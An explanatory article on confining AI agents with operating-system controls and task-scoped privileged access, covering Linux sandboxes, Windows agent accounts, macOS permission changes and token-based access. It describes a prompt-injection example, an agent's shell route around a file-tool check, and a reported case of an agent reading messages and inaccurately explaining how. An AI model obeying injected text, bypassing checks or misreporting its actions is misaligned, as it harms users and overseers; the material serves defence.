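# Building security into operating systems for AI agents: privileged access and real-time intervention

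## What does it mean to build security into an operating system for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to reach a goal. It reads files, runs commands, fetches web pages and sends messages, choosing each step based on the previous result. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's programs and controls what each of them can access. Building security into an operating system for agents means using that software to enforce limits on what an agent can access, so that the limits hold whatever text the model produces. Most early agents instead ran with all the access of the person who launched them, and their makers relied on instructions and training to keep them on task.

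Much of the theory dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It is still used in everyday computer administration, for instance in privileged access management, the practice of granting, limiting, recording and withdrawing powerful access rights. Agents complicate this because any text they read can affect what they do next.

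### From a request to a system call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model in that loop only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the loop, carries out the model's requests and keeps the session's state. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments.

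Pirch and colleagues follow one user request through the loop, to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first assembles the model's input from its standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, stored facts such as the user's location, and the request itself. The model returns a tool call for the weather service. The harness runs the call, appends the forecast to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which then returns a call to write the spreadsheet. Everything the model works from reaches it through this one list, whoever wrote it. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

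The harness is an ordinary program, and while it runs, the operating system treats it as a process with its own memory and an owner. A process normally reaches the disk or the network by making a system call, which asks the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, to do something such as open a file or a connection. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the general form, in which subjects such as users and processes ask to perform operations on objects such as files and network sockets, and an enforcement mechanism authorises the requests.

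So one act by an agent involves two requests, a tool call from the model to the harness and then a system call from a process to the kernel. The kernel gets much less information than the harness, which has the whole conversation, including what the user wanted. The system call contains a file's path and the identity of a process, and on an ordinary desktop that process runs under the user's own account.

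### What the user authorised and what the system granted

Suppose a project manager types "Publish this week's status report from the project folder." The folder holds meeting notes, a task list, last week's report and a confidential inventory spreadsheet that lists the firm's equipment with quantities and purchase prices. Status reports go on a web page that the firm's clients read. The manager has permission to open every file in the folder and to publish to the page, so any program that runs under her account has permission to do both.

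Her task needs much less than that. The agent has to read the notes and the task list, write a draft and post it to one page. She has not authorised anyone to send the inventory anywhere, yet it can reach the clients without any attacker if the model includes stock figures to make the report more complete. It can also reach them if one of the meeting notes contains an instruction, from a supplier's email, for whoever prepares the report to attach the full inventory. Either way, the kernel receives a request to read a file that the manager may read, and later a request to open a connection that she may open. It correctly allows each request, but no check covers the combination of reading the inventory and then sending it to the clients.

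Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, trace this gap to how people normally write permissions. The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of jobs and can list the permissions those jobs need, and an analyst can then compare the list with the code. An agent's developer doesn't know the task in advance, and there is no fixed code to compare. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right permissions would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its input may now contain text from strangers.

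*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security courses still teach from, uses the example of a warehouse system whose stock reports had to stay inside the company. It separates the question of who may read information from the harder question of how to control what a reader does with it afterwards, which it calls "putting strings on information". For example, a tax adviser must not pass a client's income to a mailing-list firm. Saltzer and Schroeder found few systems that attempted this kind of control. One of them, ADEPT, labelled every output file with the highest classification among its inputs. ADEPT's rule would mark the draft status report confidential as soon as the agent used the inventory in making it, even if no figure from the inventory appeared in the text.

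### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The supplier's sentence in the meeting notes is an attempt at prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) groups it with older faults that come from mixing code and data. Computers keep both in the same memory, and mixing them also exposed web applications to injection attacks. Agents separate the two even less clearly, because the text they process also steers their planning.

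Agents need to follow some of the instructions they find in documents, so telling them to ignore all of them would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent can use a tool only if the tool's documentation changes the agent's behaviour. An agent summarising one issue may also do well to follow a link to another issue that the first depends on. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an injection by where the new text came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents have no good way to establish where the text came from.

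Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, let users name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler also kept the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

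The compiler had authority from both its user and the system, and its request to write a file did not show which authority it was using. In his subtitle, Hardy points to capabilities as the solution. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give one to the compiler.

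Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, classify prompt injection through documents and tool results as a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense. In the status report example, the agent is the deputy, the manager's right to read the inventory is the authority, and the supplier, who has no such right, gets the use of it. The agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler in one respect, because it can take direction from any sentence in its input, which leaves no single argument to guard. The compiler mishandled only one argument, a file name, at a known point in its code.

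### Secure by design and secure by default

"Secure by design" and "secure by default" have had fairly settled meanings since 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US and foreign agencies issued guidance for software makers. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines a product as secure by design if it is built to reasonably protect against malicious actors trying to access devices, data and connected infrastructure. Its makers first assess the likely threats, then include protections in the product's blueprint. A product is secure by default if it withstands common attacks at no extra charge and with no further steps by the user. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, announced an expanded edition that October that also covers makers of AI systems (NSA, 2023).

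An agent product can have the first property without the second. For example, it might include a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, but ship with it switched off. The manager with the status report to publish then gets no protection from the sandbox unless she finds the setting and turns it on.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because of how each kind of rule fails. Someone could protect the project folder by listing the files that the report needs or the files that the agent must not touch. Both lists will have gaps. If a needed file is missing from the first list, the agent stops with an error and the manager notices within minutes. If a confidential file is missing from the second, the agent can open it, and nobody would notice the mistake in normal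 use.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit. Designers had assumed a benign environment, he wrote, so their controls contained accidents but did nothing against a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues see a similar problem in agent products, which treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are built on the assumption that a running program may be hostile. CISA also holds that makers cannot bolt security on later, but it accepts that an existing product can become secure by design over several iterations. Work on agents mostly has to rely on this milder view, because agents already run on Windows, macOS and Linux.

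### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Least privilege is the rule that every program and person should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, which applies both to the agent that adds stock figures to be helpful and to the case of the supplier's email. The rule also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given right.

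Anderson's principal requirement was to limit a program's references to those that an outside authority had approved for its user. Even if a computer enforced that exactly, the manager's agent could still open the inventory, because the manager can. Limiting access by user made sense for Anderson, who was worried about malicious users. An agent's access has to be limited by task, and an ordinary kernel has no description of the task.

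Some component has to enforce the limits, whatever they are. Anderson used the term "reference monitor" for the idea of checking every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it.

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
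- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of GCOS ran in a state that suspended this confinement, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS as a whole counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had already broken into GCOS, so it was not protected from tampering either.

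A rule that exists only in a prompt fails the same test. Suppose the manager's firm adds "never publish anything from the inventory" to the agent's standing instructions. No component checks the agent's actions against that line. It can only influence the model's output, so if the model returns a tool call that posts the spreadsheet, the harness posts it. The line is not tamper-proof either, because it sits in the same input as the supplier's email, and later text can override it. Pirch and colleagues observe this weakness in the instruction files of the agents they studied, where security guidance works only through the model. The rule does worst on the third requirement because, although the line is short, its effect depends on the entire neural network, which nobody can analyse to the standard that Anderson asked for.

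In an audit of published defences, Li and colleagues also conclude that rules in the system prompt meet none of the three criteria. They judge that training a model to rank instructions by source, or to keep instructions separate from data, partly meets one criterion, being impossible to bypass. Such training can make failures rarer, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain why that is not enough for a guarantee. Relying on the model's obedience puts the model inside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If a monitor refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the one per cent it allows. A prompt rule is still worth writing, since it takes only a line of text and may well keep an honest mistake off the clients' page, but it cannot be the only safeguard between the inventory and that page.

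Moving the check outside the model is not enough either. In tests on three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI), Li and colleagues found that the file tool refused some writes that succeeded through the shell, the tool that runs typed commands. The check failed because it was inside one tool, and the fix is to put it at a point that both routes must pass through. Anderson's criteria also apply only to the mechanism, not to the policy it enforces. A sandbox can meet all three and still leave the inventory as exposed as before if its policy allows access to the whole project folder.

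### Three meanings of "operating system for agents"

People use the phrase for three different things, and a claim that "the operating system blocks it" has a different strength in each.

In the plainest sense, the operating system is the host system (Windows, macOS or Linux), which runs the agent as one or more processes. Its kernel is outside both the model and the harness. If the firm runs the agent under a separate account with no right to read the inventory, the kernel blocks any attempt to read it, whether the attempt comes from the file tool, a shell command or a bug in the harness. But the host can't distinguish a status report from other data.

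A second usage treats the harness itself as an operating system. Li and colleagues give three conditions for this: the harness shares the machine's resources among several activities, programs can reach those resources only through an interface the harness controls, and the harness keeps state that affects later sessions. A plain chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, but Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT, do. Tool calls then correspond to system calls. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor, while Pirch and colleagues, in a similar analogy, treat it as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel.

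The analogy is useful mainly for showing what is absent. Li and colleagues looked for 116 textbook mechanisms and judged 65 missing. Their title refers to ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, which hardware reserves for the kernel. They use the term figuratively to mean that the agent has no second, less privileged level at which to handle a supplier's email. An agent on a laptop still has only its user's authority, and the host's kernel enforces that limit.

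The last meaning is a new layer of system software beneath agents, which treats them as its applications. Li and colleagues cite AIOS, which provides a kernel that schedules resources for agents, and MemGPT, which manages a model's limited input the way an operating system manages memory. Neither of those purposes is protection, but newer designs of this kind do aim at it. One is AgentKernel, whose developers argue for operating-system services that an agent cannot bypass. Such a layer could in principle keep information that the host lacks, such as a record that the task is a status report and a label that follows every copy of the inventory. Its strength would depend on where it ran. If it were an ordinary process under the manager's account, a shell command running under the same account might be able to alter it, and only the host's kernel could prevent that.

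## How do Windows, macOS and Linux separate an agent from its user?

A kernel can give an agent less authority than its user only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. Windows uses a separate account for the agent, while macOS checks which app is making the request. Linux offers several mechanisms, and whoever sets up the machine chooses among them.

### From file permissions to virtual machines

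On all three systems every file has an owner and rules about which accounts may read or change it. These rules alone can't separate the manager from an agent that runs under her account. Marking the inventory read-only would guard against a careless overwrite, but the agent could still read the file. It could also remove the marking, since she owns the file and the agent runs under her account.

The oldest way to separate an agent from its user is to give the agent its own account, as administrators have long done with web servers. For example, a manager can share her notes and task list with the agent's account but not her inventory. The kernel then enforces those permissions on every program the agent starts.

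Linux can also restrict a process within its account. One mechanism, seccomp, attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter on each system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. For a call that opens a file, those arguments include the memory address of the path, not the path itself. So seccomp can stop an agent from loading code into the kernel, but it can't let the agent open the meeting notes while blocking the inventory.

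Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process restrict its own access to files. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and what it needs to do in each, and the kernel blocks those operations everywhere else. This doesn't require administrator rights. The process can't lift the restrictions later, and every program it starts inherits them, so a launcher can apply them before the model reads any input. Newer versions of Landlock can also limit which network ports a program connects to, but this is of limited help because nearly all web traffic uses the same port and Landlock has no rules for particular websites.

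A container goes further by giving a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. The inventory isn't in that file system unless someone connects its folder to the container. But the processes still make system calls to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let them escape the container. A virtual machine mostly prevents such escapes by running a complete second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. An attacker who has taken over the inner kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that simulates the hardware.

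| Method | What the agent still shares with the host | Cost | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Everything the user can reach | None | Anything the user could do |
| Separate account | Kernel, network, installed programs, files open to all accounts | Someone has to share each folder the agent needs | Misuse of shared folders, sending data out |
| seccomp and Landlock | Kernel, and whatever the rules allow | Rules that fit the program; a missing one breaks it | Misuse of allowed files, attacks through allowed system calls |
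| Container | Kernel, connected folders | An image with all the agent's tools, which someone must keep current | Attacks on the kernel, misuse of connected folders |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, connected folders | Memory and disk space for a second system, slower start | Misuse of connected folders, credentials and network access |

The ranking is rough, because a virtual machine with too much connected to it can expose more than a carefully limited account. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, may be an example. According to *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026), OpenClaw on Windows runs its agent through Windows Subsystem for Linux. The current version is a light virtual machine, but it connects the computer's Windows drives by default, so a Linux program inside it can open the user's documents unless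 someone has turned that off.

### Wrapping a whole agent on Linux

Few people would assemble these parts by hand for every task. OpenShell, which NVIDIA released as open-source software in March 2026, assembles them for a whole agent. It runs the harness and everything the harness starts inside a sandbox whose limits are set in a policy file. Landlock enforces the rules on files and seccomp blocks the riskier system calls, and both sets of rules stay fixed for the life of the sandbox.

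The network needs different treatment, since an agent that can't reach its model or any website is of little use. OpenShell routes the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, which relays connections and can refuse them. The policy lists which programs may contact which hosts. It can also restrict the type of request, so that an agent can read from a code-sharing site but not write to it. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check the type of request, so it is another component the user must trust. An administrator can change the network rules while the agent runs. OpenShell also intercepts calls to the model and can redirect them, for instance to a model on the user's machine.

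NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released as an early preview, packages OpenShell with OpenClaw and a starting policy. If the agent tries to contact a host that the policy doesn't list, the proxy blocks the connection and shows it to the operator, who can approve it.

On the manager's machine, such a policy would connect the notes and the task list and allow posts to the clients' page. If the supplier's email contained instructions to send files to the supplier's server, the proxy would block the request however the email was worded, because the proxy runs outside the harness. But it wouldn't stop an agent that could read the inventory from posting it on the clients' page. The task requires access to that page, and rules about hosts and request types don't restrict what the status report contains.

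### Windows gives the agent its own account

Microsoft announced its design for separating agents from users in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in the user's apps. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes running the agent under a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights. The user can share files with that account as she would with a colleague who uses the same computer. Windows can apply different rules to the agent than to people, and its records distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

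On Windows, the agent works in an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop. The workspace limits how much of the user's screen the agent can see, and the user can watch the agent or take over. Microsoft's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), describes the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. Unlike a virtual machine, though, it shares a kernel with the user's session. Microsoft promises to treat the workspace as a security boundary under its usual servicing rules, which commits it to handling any escape from the workspace as a security flaw.

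The agent's access to the user's profile has changed during the preview. At first, switching the feature on gave the agent read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could withdraw that access only by switching the whole feature off. Builds from December 2025 prompt the user for consent by default, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice applies to all six folders together. An agent can also open any folder that all accounts on the machine can open, and use any app installed for all users.

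If the manager keeps her project folder in Documents, none of the three settings suits the status report. Always allowing access exposes the inventory along with her downloads and photographs, never allowing it blocks the task, and asking every time makes her repeat the same broad choice. She would do better to keep the project outside those six folders and share two files with the agent's account through ordinary Windows access control lists.

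Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source. If an agent turns out to be malicious or badly behaved, Windows can revoke its certificate and block it. The signature identifies the publisher and reveals tampering with the program's code, but a correctly signed agent can follow malicious instructions in a supplier's email as readily as an unsigned one.

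All of this is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. While it is off, Copilot Actions can't work on local files, which is a safe default for that one product. The default doesn't protect against a coding agent that the manager installs and starts from a terminal, because that agent never enters a workspace and still runs under her account.

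A year after the announcement, the feature was apparently still experimental. Microsoft's support page, last updated in December 2025, described it as a preview, and Microsoft promised there to add more controls before general release. In October 2026, Shivam still described agent accounts and workspaces as part of a framework under development. He contrasted them with the "AI Components" page already in Windows settings, which lists Microsoft's built-in models but not those a user has downloaded and runs through other software.

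### macOS checks which app is asking

An agent on a Mac normally runs under its user's account, but macOS also checks the permissions of the app requesting access. The part of macOS that keeps these permissions is called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, every app has needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) also lists removable drives, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups.

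Full Disk Access is the broad exception, letting an app read all of these folders as well as the data of Mail, Messages and Safari. An app can't obtain it through code, because the user has to grant it in System Settings. It doesn't override ordinary file permissions, as the Eclectic Light Company points out, so a separate account would still confine an app that had it.

When an agent running in a terminal window makes a request, macOS holds the app that launched the agent responsible. In most cases, that means Terminal's own privacy settings apply, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). The technology blogger Nick Heer says he has given Terminal Full Disk Access to avoid interruptions while he moves around his drives. Any agent he started there would ordinarily have the same access without a new prompt.

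macOS 27, the 2026 release, added two protections before the dispute over agents began. Crosley explains in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* that macOS used to prompt the user when an app tried to open data belonging to another developer's app. It now refuses by default, and the user can change this only in settings. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, relays a report that Apple also moved the permissions database to where an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer modify it. Previously, a program with that access could rewrite the list of permissions, which violated Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof.

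### The dispute over Muse

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Meta's new agent Muse had read private messages on his Mac without his permission. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* gives his account and Meta's response. Aten said Full Disk Access was off. When he asked Muse how it got the messages, it answered that it was syncing his notifications, so he suspected it was receiving previews of incoming texts.

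Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, rejected this. He said Muse can read messages only after the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in Muse. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said that Muse's explanation of its behaviour was inaccurate and that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass the protections. According to Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Aten maintained that he had expressly declined to connect Messages and had later found the connector switched on. Heer found Aten's account confusing. It seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards.

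Other developers tried to reproduce the problem. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac app to open the Messages database, which macOS blocked. He then tried going through Terminal, in case Muse had used another app's access, and macOS displayed a prompt that he thought Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's first run in a virtual machine. He concluded that Muse could have read the database without Full Disk Access only through a previously unknown flaw in macOS (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*). Tsai, a Mac developer, thinks Aten probably granted the permission and then forgot, or didn't understand what he was granting.

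These tests make it likely that Full Disk Access was on at some point, but they don't show who turned on the connector. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the connector is a setting in Muse, and macOS doesn't check it before letting an app with Full Disk Access open the database. Singleton's assurance about bugs can therefore hold only for Full Disk Access. Turning Full Disk Access off also wouldn't have erased anything Muse had already copied, which might explain part of what Aten saw without any flaw in macOS. Nobody could check this because macOS gives users no way to see what an app did with the permission, as Tsai complains.

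### What Apple changed in macOS 27.3

On 2 October 2026, days after the Muse story, Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would soon require "very explicit user action". In the developer post, which Heer reproduces, Apple attributes the change to the growing autonomy of AI agents and doesn't mention Muse. It notes that an agent with access to a messaging app also exposes the other people in the conversation. Other agents needed the permission too. Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, mentions a ChatGPT feature from August that requires Full Disk Access to read and send text messages.

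Apple added new Full Disk Access controls on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. According to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, the default button now lets a user choose particular folders when she adds an app to the list. To grant full access, she has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter her password. A red warning sign then stays next to the app in her settings. The items she must confirm include the app's ability to view her browsing history and browse as her (Engadget, *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*).

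Apple also split the permission for controlling other apps. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, a single setting in version 27.2 let an app send email, record the screen and monitor the keyboard. Version 27.3 has one setting for assistive technology and another, called System & App Protection Override, for automation. The automation setting lets a user allow an agent to work with Mail but not Messages, and require it to ask each time. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers complained they couldn't dismiss the indicator, even for window managers they had approved long ago.

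The new screens apply only to new requests. Anyone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September still has to find the setting to withdraw that access. Makers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a special right that Apple grants to an app, to keep the old procedure for new installations.

Tsai's main complaint in November was that an app still had no way to tell macOS which folders it needed, or to find out which ones the user had chosen. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not her messages or browsing history, and he could only write instructions and hope that she followed them. He also wanted a read-only option. Part of this may have changed by 4 December, when Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reported that a feature called Private Folders lets apps request specific sensitive folders instead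 of Full Disk Access. When traces of the feature appeared in the first test version, International Business Times' *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* noted that nobody knew whether it would cover the Messages database. This matters because several of these agents want Full Disk Access in order to reach the user's messages.

In early December, macOS 27.3 was still in testing. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* predicted a final release that month and reported that Apple had removed settings that let testers turn off some of the new protections.

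### Objections

Folder permissions are a poor way to limit an agent to one task, because people keep tax returns, contracts and passwords together in Documents, and both Windows and macOS allow or refuse access to Documents as a whole. The best workaround is to make a separate folder for the task. If the manager copies the notes and the task list into a new folder and shares only that, the agent can't reach the inventory under any of the methods in the table, provided that the system actually confines the agent to the folder. But the user has to do this again for every new task.

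Confinement also adds no protection within the agent's boundary. The notes, the supplier's email and the right to publish are all inside it, so instructions in the email can still affect how the agent uses the notes and what it publishes. International Business Times similarly notes that Apple's changes don't fix prompt injection. Shivam points out that Full Disk Access determines which files an app can open, but not whether a model should delete one or email it to someone. Confinement is useful because it limits the damage, which is the argument Saltzer and Schroeder made for least privilege. An injected instruction can misuse only what is inside the boundary, so an agent with access to two harmless files and one web page can at worst publish something foolish.

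App makers worry instead about agents reading data their apps are meant to protect. The messaging service Signal encrypts messages between phones, but this doesn't protect them from an agent on the phone that can read the screen or the message store. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argued in 2025 that agents with such broad access would break down the separation between apps and the operating system. That May, Signal's Windows app began blocking screenshots by default to keep conversations out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen and makes the captures searchable. macOS 27 partly meets Whittaker's objection by blocking access to other developers' data unless the user changes a setting, but the people they message have no say in that choice.

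The objection that drew the most comment in October was about Apple's power over competitors. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) called the idea that Full Disk Access exists for backup apps "nonsense". On his own Mac he had granted it to launchers, a newsreader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a football game. If Apple reserved the permission for backup software, many ordinary apps would stop working properly, and so would any agent that competes with Siri. Heer points out that Siri has access by default, because in macOS 27 users have to exclude the apps they want to keep from it. Tsai wrote that the only way Apple offered in October to share data with a rival agent was to share everything, and that Apple then discouraged people from doing so.

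The November release addressed some of these concerns. Apple kept Full Disk Access for all kinds of apps and added the narrower choices that Tsai had said were missing. The blogger John Gruber, who had feared a lockdown, concluded that the changes gave users more control over their Macs. Heer doubts that Apple's motive was to protect Siri. But according to TecnoAndroid, the same update lets Siri carry out more complex actions in Messages and manage files and folders directly. Users of a competing agent have to get through the warning screens. Heer's deeper objection is that Apple is acting as a regulator at all, and he would rather legislators wrote the rules on what software may take from a computer.

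## How should an agent be given privileged access?

Once an agent has its own account, someone has to decide what that account may do and for how long. The manager's agent needs the right to publish to the clients' page to finish the status report. But if it keeps that right for as long as the account exists, an instruction in an email it reads next month can lead it to misuse that right. Firms have long had a similar problem with administrators, who occasionally need the power to change or erase whole systems.

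### How firms lend power to administrators

Privileged access management grants powerful rights temporarily. It keeps passwords and keys in a vault, an encrypted store that releases them under set rules and can change them after use. An administrator does her daily work under an ordinary account. When she has to repair a database, she requests a higher role, gives a reason (often a support ticket number) and says how long she needs it. Once the request is approved, automatically under a rule or by a colleague, the system adds the role to her account for a limited time, such as an hour. This is just-in-time access, which a firm grants for a task and withdraws when the task ends. The alternative, standing privilege, stays in force even when no task needs it.

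In stricter arrangements, she never learns the database password. She connects to a gateway, which takes the password from the vault, logs in for her and relays her commands. This is called a brokered session, and the gateway can record it for review. When the hour is up, the system removes the role and the gateway closes the connection.

An approved administrator can still delete the wrong table during her hour of access. Firms accept that risk partly because she is trained, answers for her work and will probably stop if something looks wrong.

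### What changes when an agent holds the account

Many firms skip these precautions for agents. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, or giving agents API keys that stay valid for a long time. An API key is a string that lets a program use an online service, and it works for anyone who has a copy. The post notes that these keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the manager shares her password with her agent, the service also can't tell which of them did something.

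In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that copying the controls for human administrators wouldn't be enough either. A payroll program may run for years under one key, but an agent may run for only minutes, leaving its key usable long afterwards. An agent with a database connection and internet access can also send a table to an outside server before a monitor tuned to human activity notices, so the check has to come before each action.

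Firms may also have too many agent runs for administrators to set permissions for each by hand. Silverlock addresses this with a template for each kind of task, so that a nightly job needs one policy however many times it runs.

An agent's openness to manipulation matters most for stored secrets. A password given to a model becomes part of its input and can end up in a summary, a memory file or a message to a stranger. Human administrators can keep a password to themselves, so brokered sessions, which never reveal it, are an extra precaution for them but close to a necessity for agents.

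### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes a procedure much like Silverlock's. Both sources come from companies that sell products in this area, and neither reports a test of the whole procedure, though both build on published standards. The main one is OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. For the status report, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

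The firm's systems first establish which agent is running. When the agent starts, an identity service gives it a cryptographic identity separate from the manager's. This identity does not yet carry any permissions. OpenAI recommends also recording the session, the task and the software that makes up the agent.

The next step is to prove whom the agent acts for. The manager signs in through the firm's usual login and starts the task. The identity service then issues a task token, a signed record that names her, the agent and the job. The agent can't produce this signature, so the token stays the same even if someone writes in the supplier's email that they speak for the manager.

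The access request covers reading two files and publishing to one page, for ten minutes. In Silverlock's design, this list comes from a template that someone approved in advance, such as "publish the weekly status report", and the project and page are filled in for each run. The agent can request less than the template allows, but not more. If no template fits the job, the permissions have to be derived from the user's own words, which is much harder.

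A policy engine outside the model then checks the request against the rights of the manager and the agent, and refuses anything the task doesn't list. OpenAI wants every access request to establish who is acting, for whom, for what purpose and within what bounds, in a form that another system can verify. If the agent later needs something sensitive outside those bounds, it has to get a new grant.

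After approval, the identity service exchanges the task token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource. A trusted component outside the model holds them and attaches the right one to each outgoing request, so the model receives only the result. The DPoP standard ties each credential to a secret key held by the harness, so a stolen credential is useless without the key. As Silverlock points out, DPoP's proof covers a request's type and address but not its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request before the policy engine checks it, and then send exactly that version. Otherwise the text of the report could change between approval and publication.

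For files on the manager's own computer, a temporary permission could replace a credential. On Windows, for example, a trusted service could add the agent's account to the access control lists of the two files and remove it afterwards.

The components that enforce the rules also write the log, because an injected instruction can affect the model's account of what it did. Each entry lists the manager, the agent, the task, the operation and the outcome. For the status report, the log should show two reads, one publication and any refused attempt to open the inventory. Silverlock advises against storing every prompt and response, since they can contain personal information about other people.

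The credentials expire when the task ends or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. An agent can renew a credential during a long task, but renewal can't extend the task's time limit or add rights. OpenAI warns that terminating a task may leave a token valid at another service, so the firm also needs a way to revoke it.

### Why authority should be an intersection

Silverlock's policy engine grants only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. In set notation, where ∩ keeps the actions that belong to every set:

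effective authority = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The owner of a resource can impose further limits. Suppose the firm lets the agent read all project files and publish reports but never delete a published page. Suppose also its template for status reports calls for the project's budget summary, which this manager may not open, and permission to delete last week's report.

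| Action | Manager may | Agent may | Task needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes and task list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Publish the new report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the inventory | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete last week's report | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the budget summary | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Each refusal depends on a different column. An agent that runs under the manager's account is subject only to the first column, so it can open the inventory. An agent that runs under a powerful account shared by the whole firm is subject only to the second, so the manager could ask it for the budget figures and get them. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that this time the user uses the agent's authority.

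To apply the rule, the firm has to fill in all three columns. Most firms already have records for the first. The third takes the most work, and a careless template, such as one that lists the whole project folder, can undo much of the benefit.

### Handing part of the work to another agent

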